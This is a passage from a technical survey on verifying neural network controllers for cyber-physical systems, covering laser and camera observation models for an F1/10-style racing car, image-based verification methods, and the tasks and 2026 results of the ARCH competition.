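One network steers through 90-degree turns and along straights, and another steers through 120-degree turns. Both learned only right turns, so for left turns the controller mirrors the scan and the steering command. Other networks use the scan to classify the segment the car is in. They are sometimes wrong, since a sharp turn looks like a straight hallway from far enough away. The proof accounts for these errors by following the car under whichever steering network the classifications select. Dividing the task also made training easier. Single networks with up to 256 neurons per layer never completed a lap of a track that the combined controller could drive.

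The entry region is small: 8 centimetres across the hallway and 24 centimetres along it, with headings that span about a third of a degree and the speed fixed at 2.4 metres per second. It has to be 24 centimetres long because the controller reads a scan only ten times a second and may notice a new segment up to 24 centimetres late. For the proof, the group enlarged the region slightly and cut it into 1,000 pieces of 5 by 5 millimetres for each turn. Verifying a piece took 5.8 hours on average for the 90-degree right turn and 12.2 hours for the 120-degree right turn, where the rays reach more walls and the proof branches more often. Some pieces split into more than 70 branches and took over 60 hours.

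The proofs for the four turns took about 36,500 hours in total, or a little over four years on one core. The group also ran the proofs without the 24 centimetres of uncertainty along the track, which reduced the number of pieces per turn from 1,000 to 20 and the total time to about 208 hours. Including that one uncertain dimension therefore multiplied the time by about 175, because there were 50 times as many pieces and each took about 3.5 times as long.

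The proof is sound and covers every start in the entry region, but only for a simulated car with a perfect laser. The car had to stay at least 0.15 metres from the walls, half the distance required in the 2020 study. Ivanov and colleagues again used only 21 rays to limit the computing time, of which the networks again accounted for a small share, about 5 per cent.

### Estimating the risk of faulty readings

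Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, replaced the proof with a statistical estimate. They simulated the car many times and recorded the smallest margin in each run, where the margin is how far the car is outside the forbidden distance from the walls. They then reversed the sign of these margins, so that a higher number means more danger, and calculated an upper bound on the value at risk that holds with 95 per cent confidence. At the 90 per cent level, a value at risk of −0.05 means that at least 90 per cent of runs keep a margin of 5 centimetres or more.

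The group trained six controllers and tested each with three models of the laser, running 50,000 simulations for every combination. One model gives the true distances plus a little noise. Another removes five randomly chosen rays for a whole run. The third is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network trained to produce data that a second network can't distinguish from real data. It learned from scans recorded in the real hallway during the 2020 study.

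With nearly perfect readings, all six controllers passed, with values between −0.091 and −0.037. The values rose to between 0.026 and 0.165 with five missing rays and to between 0.055 and 0.122 with the GAN, so every controller failed at the 90 per cent level under both fault models. The controller with the best value under nearly perfect readings had the worst under the GAN, so choosing a controller by its safety margin in an ideal simulation would have been a mistake.

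These figures depend on how accurately the GAN models real scans. Cleaveland and colleagues compared the controllers' steering commands on the GAN's scans with their commands on real scans. For all six controllers, the GAN produced a closer match than the other two models. But the comparison covered only the first three seconds of each run, before the turn, and for one controller the commands still differed considerably.

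The group also derived a theoretical upper bound on the real system's risk by adding the largest expected difference between the real and modelled trajectories to the risk in the model. For the controller that did best under the GAN, the bound was 0.81, while the value estimated directly was 0.055. The bound is correct but far too loose to show that a controller is safe in a hallway 1.5 metres wide.

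This kind of statistical guarantee applies to runs drawn at random from the simulated conditions, so a controller can pass at the 90 per cent level and still crash every time it starts from one particular point.

### A proof that includes the faults

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, included the faults in a worst-case proof. Their observation model first computes the ideal scan with the usual geometric formulas. A neural network then uses this scan and the car's position and heading to predict which rays a reflection would deflect. The model sets the readings of those rays to the maximum of five metres and leaves the others unchanged.

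The network learned these decisions from 115 real runs from the 2020 study. It predicts one fault pattern for each position and heading, so the tool branches only where it cannot determine which pattern the network predicts. This keeps the proof manageable, but the proof covers only the faults the network predicts.

The group placed a small network, called a denoiser, in front of the steering network and trained it to turn faulty scans back into ideal ones. They then used Verisig, whose second version they had published in 2021, to verify a right turn from the same 20-centimetre starting range as in 2020. The proof required splitting this range into 8,236 pieces averaging 0.024 millimetres wide, whereas 5-millimetre pieces had been enough for the same steering network with perfect readings. Each piece took about three hours to verify, so running them one after another would take 2.8 years.

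The fault model's accuracy is uncertain, because the group trained and tested it on the same 115 runs. The version used in the proof classified all 21 rays correctly in 87 per cent of scans. Larger versions reached 98 and 100 per cent, but the group chose the size partly by what Verisig could handle. Without the denoiser, four controllers drove safely in 88, 92, 98 and 29 per cent of simulated runs with the fault model, compared with 80, 90, 90 and 0 per cent of runs in the real hallway. The simulation therefore identified the worst controller but overstated the safety of all four. Waite and colleagues left test drives with the denoiser to future work, so it is unknown whether the verified combination would have prevented the crashes.

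### A network that draws the camera image

A short formula can compute a laser reading from the positions of the walls, but usually no such formula exists for a camera image, which depends on shapes, textures and light. One solution is to train a second network, called a generator, to produce the image the camera would record in each state.

Katz, Corso and colleagues used this approach for aircraft taxiing in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2022). The controller has to keep the aircraft near the runway centreline using camera images of the runway. The relevant state is the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading relative to the centreline. The group trained a GAN on simulated images to generate the camera view for each pair of these values. The GAN also takes random inputs that vary details such as the runway's appearance.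 Connecting the generator's output to the controller's input gives a single network that turns a few numbers into a steering command, and existing tools can verify a network with so few inputs.

The proof covers every image the generator can produce from the chosen range of random inputs. If the real camera records an image outside that set, such as one with a shadow that never appeared in training, the proof does not apply.

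Waite and colleagues used a similar method on mountain car, the problem of driving an underpowered car out of a valley, for which Verisig had verified a controller in 2018. Their controller received a 20-by-30-pixel grey image instead of the car's position, but it still received the true speed, which a single image cannot show. One network drew the clean image for each position, and others changed its contrast or blurred it. Using Verisig, they proved that the car climbs the hill with a score of at least 90 for a range of starting positions, contrast levels and amounts of blur.

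The original version, which read the position directly, needed 13 pieces. The image version needed 4,145 across three combinations of contrast and blur. Each piece took 13 to 17 hours on average, so running them one after another would take almost eight years. Most of this increase probably comes from the added networks and the uncertain contrast and blur, since the car itself did not change.

To check the image models, the group compared the controller's first-stage position estimates from true and generated images. The estimates differed by up to 0.09, about half the width of the starting range, and the proof does not account for this difference.

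### A world model without random inputs

The random inputs of a GAN complicate a proof because they have no physical meaning, and so no natural limit on their range. A wide range makes the proof cover images that the camera would never record. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed these inputs in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*. Their world model is a network that generates exactly one 96-by-96-pixel image for each state.

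To focus training on the parts of the image that affect the controller, the group covered small patches of each training image and measured how much the controller's command changed. Pixels in influential patches then counted more towards the training error than background pixels. The group also added a penalty whenever the controller gave different commands for the drawn image and the true one. On mountain car, this penalty made the images slightly less accurate pixel by pixel but made the predictions of the car's motion more accurate, reducing their average deviation from runs with the true camera from 3.05 to 0.07 per cent of the state range.

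The tool applies bound propagation to the world model and the controller together, and follows each box of starting states for 20 steps. The group compared its model with a GAN on mountain car, a pendulum, the cart and pole, and a car braking behind a stopped vehicle in the driving simulator CARLA. The computed range of safety margins was 1.9 to 69 times as wide with the GAN as with the group's model.

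The group also changed how the tool splits the starting set. A box can be undecided because it contains both safe and unsafe states or because the bounds on it are too loose. In the first case, the tool cuts the box where simulations suggest the boundary between safe and unsafe states lies. In the second, it cuts along the variable that most changes the controller's commands over the simulated run. For the cart and pole, this can be the cart's speed, which determines where the cart appears in later images even though no single image shows it. After 800 seconds of computing, this method left 8 per cent of the cart and pole's starting set undecided, compared with 22 per cent when the tool halved every variable.

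A more precise kind of bound propagation gave tighter bounds but took 53 to 98 seconds per box, compared with one or two seconds for the default method. For the braking car, it reduced the range of safety margins from 0.62 to 0.23. The image part of the loop still caused most of the remaining over-approximation, just as the laser model had caused most of the difficulty in the racing car study.

The proof is sound for the loop that contains the world model. For the loop with the camera, there is only a measured deviation, which averaged at most 0.8 per cent of the state range for the three simple tasks and 4.5 per cent for the braking car, over 20 starting states per system. The "real" camera in these comparisons was a simulator's renderer. The horizon was also short. For the cart and pole it was 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, compared with ten seconds in the competition.

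### Moving the parts of a known picture

A simple enough scene doesn't require a learned model. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) calculates guaranteed bounds on every pixel's value from the geometry of the scene.

Verification tools for image classifiers usually allow each pixel to vary independently by a small amount. This assumption does not suit a moving camera or object, because a slight turn can change every pixel by a large amount. Estornell and colleagues instead divide the image into its moving parts and describe how each part moves as the system's state changes. Their most complicated example is the acrobot, a two-link arm. The first link rotates by θ₁ around a fixed point. The second rotates by θ₂ and shifts with the end of the first link, by r cos θ₁ and r sin θ₁, where r is the length of the first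 link in pixels.

Each part has a mask α, which is 1 where the part covers the background and 0 elsewhere, with values in between at the edges. With a single part, the value of a pixel is

pixel = α · part + (1 − α) · background

where the part and its mask move together. For a range of angles, a tool called DeepG computes two linear functions of the angle for each pixel, one that always stays below the pixel's value and one that always stays above it. The method combines these functions for all parts and passes the result through the controller by bound propagation. From there it computes reachable sets step by step in the usual way.

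The resulting sets contain every state the simulated system can reach, which a learned image model cannot guarantee. An earlier method for aircraft landing, NNLander-VeriF, also derived exact image constraints from the camera's position, but it allowed only one combined rotation and shift of the whole view. The new method lets several objects move in different ways.

Estornell and colleagues tested it on a pendulum, the cart and pole, and the acrobot, with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. They computed reachable sets for several steps and compared them with sampled states, but did not try to prove a safety requirement. The sets grew looser with every step, especially for the acrobot's second link. They were also looser for larger images, but each image size had its own controller, so the controllers' behaviour may explain the difference.

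The method needs equations of motion and a scene that divides into separate objects. These requirements are easy to meet for a pole on a plain background, but a street has shadows, reflections and vehicles of unknown shape. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that real applications would need a further guarantee to cover the gap between simulation and reality.

### A small stand-in for the image controller

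Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, avoided modelling the camera. They trained small networks to imitate the image controller using the state instead of images, verified these networks, and then added a statistical allowance for the difference between them and the image controller. The method requires images labelled with the true states, which an engineer could collect in a test facility with additional position sensors.

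The stand-ins have to copy the image controller closely, and their output has to change slowly with the input, which keeps reachable sets tight. Training optimizes for both but prioritizes accurate copying when they conflict. A single stand-in was usually not accurate enough everywhere, so the group used four for the pendulum, four for the cart and pole, and ten for mountain car, each covering part of the starting set.

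To measure the difference, they divided the starting set into regions and drew 60 random starting states in each. From each state they ran the system once with the image controller and once with the stand-in, and recorded the largest distance between the two runs. They used the third largest of the 60 distances as the allowance.

The choice of the third largest comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If we draw one more starting state at random, its distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 61, so the chance that it exceeds the third largest of the first 60 is at most 3/61, or 4.9 per cent. The stand-in's reachable set, widened by the allowance, therefore contains a new run of the image controller with probability at least 95 per cent.

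The argument above covers only one randomly drawn run of the image controller, although Geng and colleagues state their theorem for its whole reachable set. On average, up to 5 per cent of starting states may still behave worse than the allowance permits, and these may all lie in the same dangerous region. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling weakens the exhaustive guarantee of formal verification.

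The experiments used about 40,000 small verification runs for the pendulum, 14,000 for mountain car and 50,000 for the cart and pole. Each system took about six hours in total, or roughly 0.5 to 1.5 seconds per run. The group judged the results against simulations, counting a small cell of starting states as safe if ten random runs from it all reached the goal.

| System | Safe cells that the method verified | Verified cells that were safe |
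|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 79% | 99.9% |
| Mountain car | 72% | 97.9% |
| Cart and pole | 75% | 100% |

About 2 per cent of the verified mountain car cells were unsafe. The method permits up to 5 per cent, whereas a sound method would permit none. The group also tried an allowance for the difference between the two controllers' commands instead of their trajectories. This version verified only 41 per cent of the safe cells for the pendulum and 27 per cent for mountain car, because errors in the commands build up over the run. Adding substantial noise to the state before rendering the image reduced the share of safe mountain car cells that the main method could verify from 72 to 42 per cent.

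### Large images and small plants

In these studies, the observations grew from 21 laser distances to 30,000 pixel values, but the plants stayed small. The taxiing task, too, depends on only two state variables.

| System | Values in the observation | State variables | Studied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 21 | 4 | Ivanov and colleagues; Cleaveland and colleagues; Waite and colleagues |
| Mountain car | 600 | 2 | Waite and colleagues |
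| Mountain car | 9,216 | 2 | Geng and colleagues, 2025 |
| Braking car | 9,216 | 2, plus 2 unknown constants | Geng and colleagues, 2025 |
| Pendulum | up to 30,000 | 2 | Estornell and colleagues |
| Cart and pole | up to 30,000 | 4 | Estornell and colleagues |
| Acrobot | up to 30,000 | 4 | Estornell and colleagues |

In their 2023 paper, Geng and colleagues attribute their narrow choice of systems to the difficulty of engineering image-based control and state-based verification for the same system. The controller needs images to train on, while the verification tool needs equations of motion in a form it can process.

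Extra pixels also increased computing time far less than an extra uncertain state dimension did. When Estornell and colleagues enlarged the image from 25 by 25 to 100 by 100 pixels, a 16-fold increase in pixels, the time to bound the image grew only 4-fold for the cart and pole and 12-fold for the pendulum. For the racing car, one more uncertain state dimension had multiplied the computing time by 175.

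Cleaveland and colleagues' work is an exception, but it fits this explanation. Besides the racing car, they studied an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. They used a model with five state variables and a detailed physics simulator whose internal equations they did not need. Their method only samples runs, so a complicated plant does not require more pieces. The controller, however, takes only two inputs, the vehicle's heading and its distance from the pipeline.

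The amount of computation alone may not explain why the camera studies stopped at four state variables. The 2023 method divided the cart and pole's starting set into five parts per dimension, which gave 625 regions. The competition's quadrotor starts with six uncertain dimensions, so the same division would give 15,625 regions and require 937,500 sampled starting states. That is only slightly more simulation than the 900,000 runs that Cleaveland and colleagues carried out for the racing car. The number of verification runs would also increase, and only an experiment could show whether the reachable sets would be tight enough to prove anything.

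## The twelve control tasks of the ARCH competition

The groups that studied laser and camera controllers mostly tested their own methods on systems they had picked, so their results are hard to compare. In the ARCH competition, developers run their verification tools on a shared set of control tasks every year and publish the results in a joint report. ARCH is a workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems, and its competition has had a category for neural network controllers since 2019. In 2026, the four participating tools together verified or falsified all but two of the category's 23 benchmark instances, most within seconds.

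### From a collection of examples to a competition

In 2019 researchers had few methods for verifying closed loops and no common examples to compare them on. *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau et al., 2019) therefore presented a collection of plants with two to six state variables, controlled by networks of eleven to a few hundred neurons. Three tasks came from OpenAI Gym, a library of practice problems for reinforcement learning: the cart and pole, the two-link acrobot and the mountain car. Others included a quadrotor simplified to six variables and a car with cruise control. All the networks had ReLU neurons in their hidden layers, which suited the tools available at the time.

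At least one of the early requirements was impossible to meet if read literally. In the nonlinear cart and pole task, the controller had to bring the pole exactly upright and keep it there, but it always had to push the cart left or right with full force, which cannot hold a pole perfectly still. The 2026 version of the task allows a deviation of 0.001, and the network's output sets how hard the cart accelerates.

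The cruise control task has kept the same starting set and requirement, so its solving times give a rough measure of progress. One car follows another, the car in front suddenly brakes, and the verification tool has to prove that the gap stays safe for the next five seconds. The safe gap is 10 metres plus the distance the rear car covers in 1.4 seconds. In 2019 the tool NNV took 305 seconds to prove this for a network with five hidden layers of 20 neurons. In the 2025 competition NNV took 27 seconds, according to the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025). In 2026 CORA and CROWN-Reach took about three seconds each, and JuliaReach took half a second. Some of this speed-up comes from better hardware, since the 2019 run used a desktop computer and the competition now uses a 64-core server.

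In 2024, the organisers added two tasks and changed the specifications of three others, which brought the total to twelve (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024, *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*). They have used the same twelve tasks since, but the participants have changed. GoTube, a statistical tool, took part in 2024, immrax joined in 2025, and NNV was absent in 2026.

The organisers run every tool on the same server, but the developers choose their tool's settings separately for each task and have known the tasks for years. The results therefore show what experts can achieve on familiar problems, and a new user with a new plant should expect worse. The organisers do not rank the tools, and they acknowledge that their choice of tasks may favour some tools.

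### The tasks and the 2026 results

The table lists the twelve tasks in the 2026 report by Sasaki and colleagues. An entry such as 3 × 64 means three hidden layers of 64 neurons each. The report gives no layer sizes for four of the tasks.

| Task | State variables | Hidden layers | Control steps | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 | Keep a safe distance from a braking car |
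| TORA, a cart on a spring with a rotating weight inside | 4 | 3 × 100 or 3 × 20 | 20 or 10 | Stay inside a box, or reach a target region |
| Unicycle, a simple car model | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 | Reach a small target region |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advice given | Nine networks of 5 × 20 | 10 | Stay more than 100 feet above or below another aircraft |
| Single pendulum | 2 | – | 20 | Keep the angle between 0 and 1 from 0.5 seconds on |
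| Double pendulum | 4 | – | 20 | Keep both angles and both angular speeds inside a box |
| Airplane | 12 | – | 20 | Keep the sideways position and three angles within 1 of zero |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | 3 × 64 | 30 | Avoid an unsafe region |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | Reach an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | Obey a speed limit that depends on distance |
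| Navigation | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | Avoid an obstacle and finish in a goal region |
| Cart and pole | 4 | – | 500 | Balance to within 0.001 from second 8 on |

The four tools differ mainly in how they describe sets of states. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, whose sides can curve. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach follow the plant with polynomials plus an interval that bounds the remaining error, as Verisig did for the racing car. For the network, CROWN-Reach computes linear bounds by bound propagation, and JuliaReach uses ordinary zonotopes, which are convex and have flat sides. immrax builds a larger system whose variables are bounds on the original system's state, so that one simulated trajectory of the larger system encloses every trajectory of the original.

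Several tasks come in more than one version, so there are 23 instances in all. The next table shows the outcomes, with times in seconds. A dash means the developers reported no result.

| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Verified, 3.2 | Verified, 2.9 | Verified, 0.5 | Verified, 0.1 |
| TORA, stay in box | Verified, 9.0 | Verified, 2.9 | Verified, 66 | – |
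| TORA, reach target (2 controllers) | Verified, 2.4 and 4.7 | Verified, 5.9 and 7.1 | Verified, 0.1 each | Verified, 0.04 each |
| Unicycle | Verified, 8.0 | Verified, 10.5 | Verified, 7.1 | – |
| Collision avoidance (8 instances) | 3 verified, 5 falsified | 3 verified, 5 falsified | 2 verified, 2 falsified | – |
| Single pendulum | Verified, 4.1 | Verified, 0.6 | Verified, 4.1 | Falsified, 0.03 |
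| Double pendulum, "less robust" | Unknown | Verified, 67 | Verified, 825 | – |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | Falsified, 5.6 | Falsified, 1.2 | Falsified, 0.4 | – |
| Airplane | Falsified, 6.8 | Falsified, 6.1 | Falsified, 1.9 | – |
| Attitude control | Verified, 5.2 | Verified, 3.2 | Verified, 7.2 | Contradictory |
| Quadrotor | Verified, 33 | Verified, 3,466 | Smaller initial set only, 9.5 | – |
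| Spacecraft docking | Unknown | – | Smaller initial set only, 7.5 | – |
| Navigation, standard controller | Verified, 412 | Verified, 135 | Not verified | – |
| Navigation, robust controller | Verified, 2.3 | Verified, 22 | Verified, 7.6 | Verified, 33 |
| Cart and pole | Smaller initial set only, 227 | Unknown | – | – |

No tool was best on every task. CORA verified the quadrotor about a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach, but it could not verify the "less robust" double pendulum controller. CROWN-Reach verified that controller in about a minute by cutting the initial set into 225 pieces. JuliaReach used only 72 pieces but took almost 14 minutes.

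The names of the two double pendulum controllers, "less robust" and "more robust", are misleading. All three tools that tried the "more robust" controller falsified it, but it faces a stricter test. It must keep the four state variables between −1.5 and 1.5, while the "less robust" controller may let them range from −1.7 to 2. If the pendulum starts with every variable at 1.3, the highest value in the initial set, the "more robust" controller lets at least one variable leave the allowed range within 18 control steps.

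### Two plants with twelve state variables

The quadrotor is the only task in the suite whose plant has more than six state variables. The drone starts near altitude zero and has to climb to about 1. The initial set covers a range of 0.8 in each of the three positions and three velocities.

CROWN-Reach cut this set into 1,024 pieces by dividing each position into eight parts and one of the three velocities into two. The proof took almost an hour, even though the tool checked the pieces in parallel. JuliaReach could not verify the full set, although its developers' simulations suggest that the controller is correct. The tool did verify a set 100 times narrower in each of the six uncertain dimensions, with a trillionth of the original volume. If every piece of that size took 9.5 seconds, verifying the full set one piece at a time would take about 300,000 years.

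CORA answered the same question in 33 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the shapes of the sets probably matter. JuliaReach passes the network a convex set at every control step, which cannot fit a curved set tightly, while CORA can keep the curve. This suggests that a better description of the set can sometimes replace a great deal of splitting, although CORA's failure on the double pendulum shows that it does not always.

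The quadrotor is also an easier test than one might expect from its twelve variables, because only six of them are uncertain at the start and the specification restricts only the altitude. The yaw rate stays at zero for the whole flight, because the model applies no torque around the vertical axis and the drone's moments of inertia around the other two axes are equal.

The airplane also has twelve state variables, and its initial set is larger, 1 wide in three velocities and three angles. But its controller is unsafe. JuliaReach's developers started the airplane with the highest permitted value of every variable, and it drifted too far sideways within seven control steps. CORA and CROWN-Reach also found unsafe runs, and all three tools finished in under seven seconds.

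A tool can falsify a controller by enclosing a single trajectory, and it does not need to split a single starting point. The airplane results therefore show that the tools can find and confirm a fault in a twelve-variable plant, which is useful in practice, but they provide no evidence that the tools could prove a good airplane controller safe. The organisers would need a better controller or a smaller initial set to test that.

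### Five hundred control steps

The cart and pole task has only four state variables, but it runs for 500 control steps, ten times as long as any other task in the suite, and its specification allows a deviation of only 0.001.

CORA verified the task only after its developers shrank the initial set to 40 per cent of its original width in every dimension. The smaller set has 0.4⁴, or about 2.6 per cent, of the original volume. CROWN-Reach lists an unknown result for a task called "Balancing", which is presumably this one. The organisers suspect that the frequent control steps cause the difficulty, because each step adds some over-approximation.

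Splitting the initial set into smaller boxes might still solve this task. If each box had 40 per cent of the original width, three per dimension would cover the full set, making 81 boxes. At 227 seconds each, the time CORA's run took, the proof would take about five hours. But CORA verified the box in the middle of the set, where the pole starts closest to upright. Boxes near the edge are probably harder, and some may need further splitting.

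GoTube's developers took a different approach in 2024. Their tool uses optimisation over sampled runs to calculate a tube that encloses the trajectories, so errors do not build up from one step to the next. They named the cart and pole as an example of a system that GoTube can handle but step-by-step methods struggle with. However, GoTube's result holds only with a chosen level of confidence, so it is not a proof like those the other tools provide.

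### A simple spacecraft with a strict speed limit

Spacecraft docking looks easy on paper. A 12-kilogram spacecraft approaches another one, and its four state variables are its position (x, y) and velocity (vx, vy) relative to the target. The equations of motion are linear. The specification is a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft gets closer:

√(vx² + vy²) ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 · √(x² + y²)

No tool has verified the full task. The organisers attribute this to its specification, the only nonlinear one in the suite. Most specifications define a box or a limit on one variable, and a tool can easily check whether a set stays inside. This one requires comparing two square roots that depend on all four variables.

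The results suggest this is at most part of the explanation. CORA's developers report that the reachable set "explodes over time" even though simulated runs look stable. A set that large would make most specifications hard to prove, including linear ones. JuliaReach verified the same nonlinear speed limit when its developers halved the range of starting velocities, so the tools can handle the formula.

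The choice of initial set makes the task much harder. Both position coordinates start between 70 and 106 metres, and both velocities between −0.28 and 0.28 metres per second. At the nearest corner, the spacecraft is 99 metres from its target, where the speed limit is 0.403 metres per second and the fastest starting speed is 0.396. The initial margin is therefore less than 2 per cent, so even a slight over-approximation of the speed in the first few seconds makes the proof fail.

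With the halved velocities, the fastest starting speed is 0.198, below the 0.2 that the rule allows at any distance. JuliaReach therefore began its successful proof with a margin of about half the speed limit. Certificates, which need no step-by-step propagation, are another approach to the docking task.

### Controllers trained to be verifiable

The organisers designed the navigation task to measure how much the training method affects verification. A robot starts near the point (3, 3) and must avoid a square obstacle and finish near the origin. The task has two controllers with the same architecture. One comes from standard reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network according to its behaviour at individual states. The other comes from a method that adjusts the network according to its behaviour across a set of states around each training state. This discourages the network from reacting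 sharply to small changes in the state.

CORA took 412 seconds to verify the standard controller, which needed repeated splitting, and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one. CROWN-Reach took 135 seconds and 640 pieces for the standard controller, and 22 seconds and 25 pieces for the robust one. JuliaReach in 2026 and NNV in 2025 could verify only the robust controller.

Both versions have the same plant, specification and network size, so none of these can explain the difference. The racing car study also suggested that difficulty depends on more than network size, since some of its small networks were harder to verify than larger ones. But the training algorithm, the number of neurons and the path of the car all varied in that study. The navigation task isolates the effect of training much better, although it compares only one controller of each kind.

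The benefit could be much larger for a plant with more uncertain variables. The robot's angle and speed start at zero, so only its two position coordinates need splitting. If six variables needed equally fine splitting, CROWN-Reach's 640 pieces would become 640³, or about 262 million, while the 25 pieces for the robust controller would become 15,625. This is only an extrapolation, but it suggests that engineers who can choose how to train a controller may gain more from that choice than from a faster tool.

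It also complicates benchmark design, because a suite that contains only controllers trained for verification would overstate how well the tools work on ordinary controllers. Sasaki and colleagues avoid this by including both kinds, but they do not report whether the robust controller drives as well as the standard one in other respects, such as how quickly it reaches the goal.

### Tools that answered different questions

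Some results in the same row of the table are for different problems. The tasks assume a digital controller, which holds each command until the next reading. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach model the controller this way, except in the special programs that CORA and JuliaReach use for collision avoidance. immrax cannot represent held commands and instead assumes that the network reacts continuously.

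This assumption changes the result for the single pendulum. The other three tools verified that the angle stays between 0 and 1 from 0.5 seconds on. Under continuous feedback, a pendulum that starts at the upper corner of the initial set is still outside this range at 0.5 seconds, so the specification fails. Both results can be correct because the closed loops differ. Likewise, immrax's proofs for the four instances it verified assume continuous feedback, so they do not establish that the controllers are safe when they hold each command for 0.1 to 0.5 seconds.

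immrax's result for attitude control is unclear. The table in the 2026 report lists it as falsified, but the accompanying text states that immrax verified the task. The 2025 report contains the same contradiction. In the 2025 summary, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues write that immrax found counterexamples for both the single pendulum and attitude control. However, neither report shows a violating run for attitude control, while both describe one for the pendulum. The task description adds to the confusion. Sasaki and colleagues define a region that the system should not reach, and then write that they want to show that this specification does not hold. The other three tools proved that the system avoids the region, so at least for the intended closed loop the answer is clear.

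In the collision avoidance task, one of nine networks advises the pilot every second, for example to climb or to stop descending, and the pilot responds with one of up to three accelerations. The original specification requires safety for every choice the pilot could make. Not all tools could handle so many combinations, so the organisers also allowed a version in which the pilot always picks the middle acceleration and another in which the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

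The eight instances combine four initial vertical speeds with two kinds of pilot. At −19.5 feet per second, the aircraft stay apart with either pilot. At −22.5 they stay apart only with the pilot who picks the middle acceleration, and at −25.5 and −28.5 neither pilot avoids a near-collision. These failures also answer the original question for the last three speeds, because one permitted sequence of choices that leads to a near-collision is a counterexample. The proofs at −19.5 do not answer it, because always picking the acceleration that looks worst is not necessarily the worst behaviour over the whole encounter. The acceleration that looks worst in one second might lead to better advice in the next.

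### How much of the suite is left

Tools have settled 21 of the 23 instances as the competition defines them, and CROWN-Reach alone settled all 21. Spacecraft docking and the cart and pole are still open, though tools have verified both on smaller initial sets.

Of the 21 settled instances, 14 are proofs and seven are falsifications. Eight of the 21 come from collision avoidance, and each took CROWN-Reach less than half a second. Thirteen of the proofs concern plants with at most six state variables, and the other concerns the quadrotor. The high total is therefore weak evidence that larger plants can be verified.

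Sasaki and colleagues report that essentially the same instances were verified, falsified and left unknown in 2026 as in 2025. The main change was that JuliaReach became faster after its developers rewrote part of its software. Its time fell from 40 to 14 minutes on the double pendulum and from 232 to 66 seconds on TORA with the ReLU controller. The year before, returning participants had verified only one additional instance.

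The organisers call the networks "fairly simple", with no more than about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and note that other tools can analyse much larger networks in isolation. The airplane's controller has the most inputs, with twelve, compared with 21 in the simplest version of the racing car and hundreds or thousands of pixels for the camera controllers. None of the twelve tasks includes a laser or camera. The controllers receive the state itself or simple functions of it, such as the distance between two cars. The observation model, which took up most of the effort in the racing car study, therefore plays almost no role here.

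Sasaki and colleagues conclude that harder tasks would push developers to improve their tools, and suggest bigger networks, plants with more complicated motion or specifications that are harder to prove. They kept the old tasks for another year because several are still open and because a stable suite lets researchers track progress. Because the suite stayed the same, for example, researchers could see that JuliaReach had become three times as fast on the double pendulum. But with only two instances unresolved, the suite now measures little apart from speed. The organisers could add harder tasks and keep the old ones for comparison, much as they did in 2024. The organisers also hope that a standard file format would make it easier for new tools to join.

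### New methods on the old tasks

Researchers outside the competition also use the suite, often with changes. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) used three of its plants (TORA, the unicycle and attitude control) but trained their own controllers. For each plant, they trained one controller with as many neurons as the ARCH version, one with half as many and one with twice as many.

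The FABRIC method computes reachable sets forward from the initial set for most of the time steps, then works backward from the end for the remaining few. To prove that the system reaches its goal, FABRIC looks for a set of states from which every run reaches the goal, and checks that the last forward set lies inside it. To prove safety, it computes a set that contains every state from which a run could reach the unsafe region. It then checks that the last forward set does not overlap this set and that no earlier forward set touches the unsafe region.

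The backward set that leads to danger may be too large, because this only makes the proof more cautious. The backward set that leads to the goal may be too small, but it must not be too large, or the tool would rely on states that might miss the goal. FABRIC finds a candidate for the second set by sampling and then confirms it with a sound forward computation.

The next table compares the times, in seconds, of FABRIC and a purely forward method. One forward run checks both safety and whether the system reaches the goal. FABRIC needs a separate run for each, so its times are the sum of the two runs.

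| Plant | Method | Half as many neurons | Same number | Twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | Forward only | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| TORA | FABRIC | 17 | 17 | 26 |
| Unicycle | Forward only | 1,303 | 1,158 | 2,928 |
| Unicycle | FABRIC | 573 | 521 | 793 |
| Attitude control | Forward only | 6,980 | 5,823 | 7,223 |
| Attitude control | FABRIC | 12,366 | 10,808 | 14,841 |

FABRIC was two to four times as fast as the forward method on the unicycle, but slower on the other two plants. For attitude control, the safety proof alone took a little under 60 per cent of the forward method's time. The slow part was finding states that are certain to reach the goal.

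Network size has surprisingly little effect on the running time of the forward method. Between the smallest and largest controllers, the number of neurons per layer quadruples, but the time grows by a factor of only 1.7 for TORA, 2.2 for the unicycle and 1.03 for attitude control. The time varies far more between plants. The unicycle took hundreds of times as long as TORA, although both have four state variables. The unicycle runs for 50 steps instead of 20, and its equations multiply the speed by the sine and cosine of the heading, while TORA's are almost linear. Larger networks alone would therefore not have made the tasks much harder in these experiments. However, the group trained each controller separately, so differences in behaviour may hide part of the effect of size.

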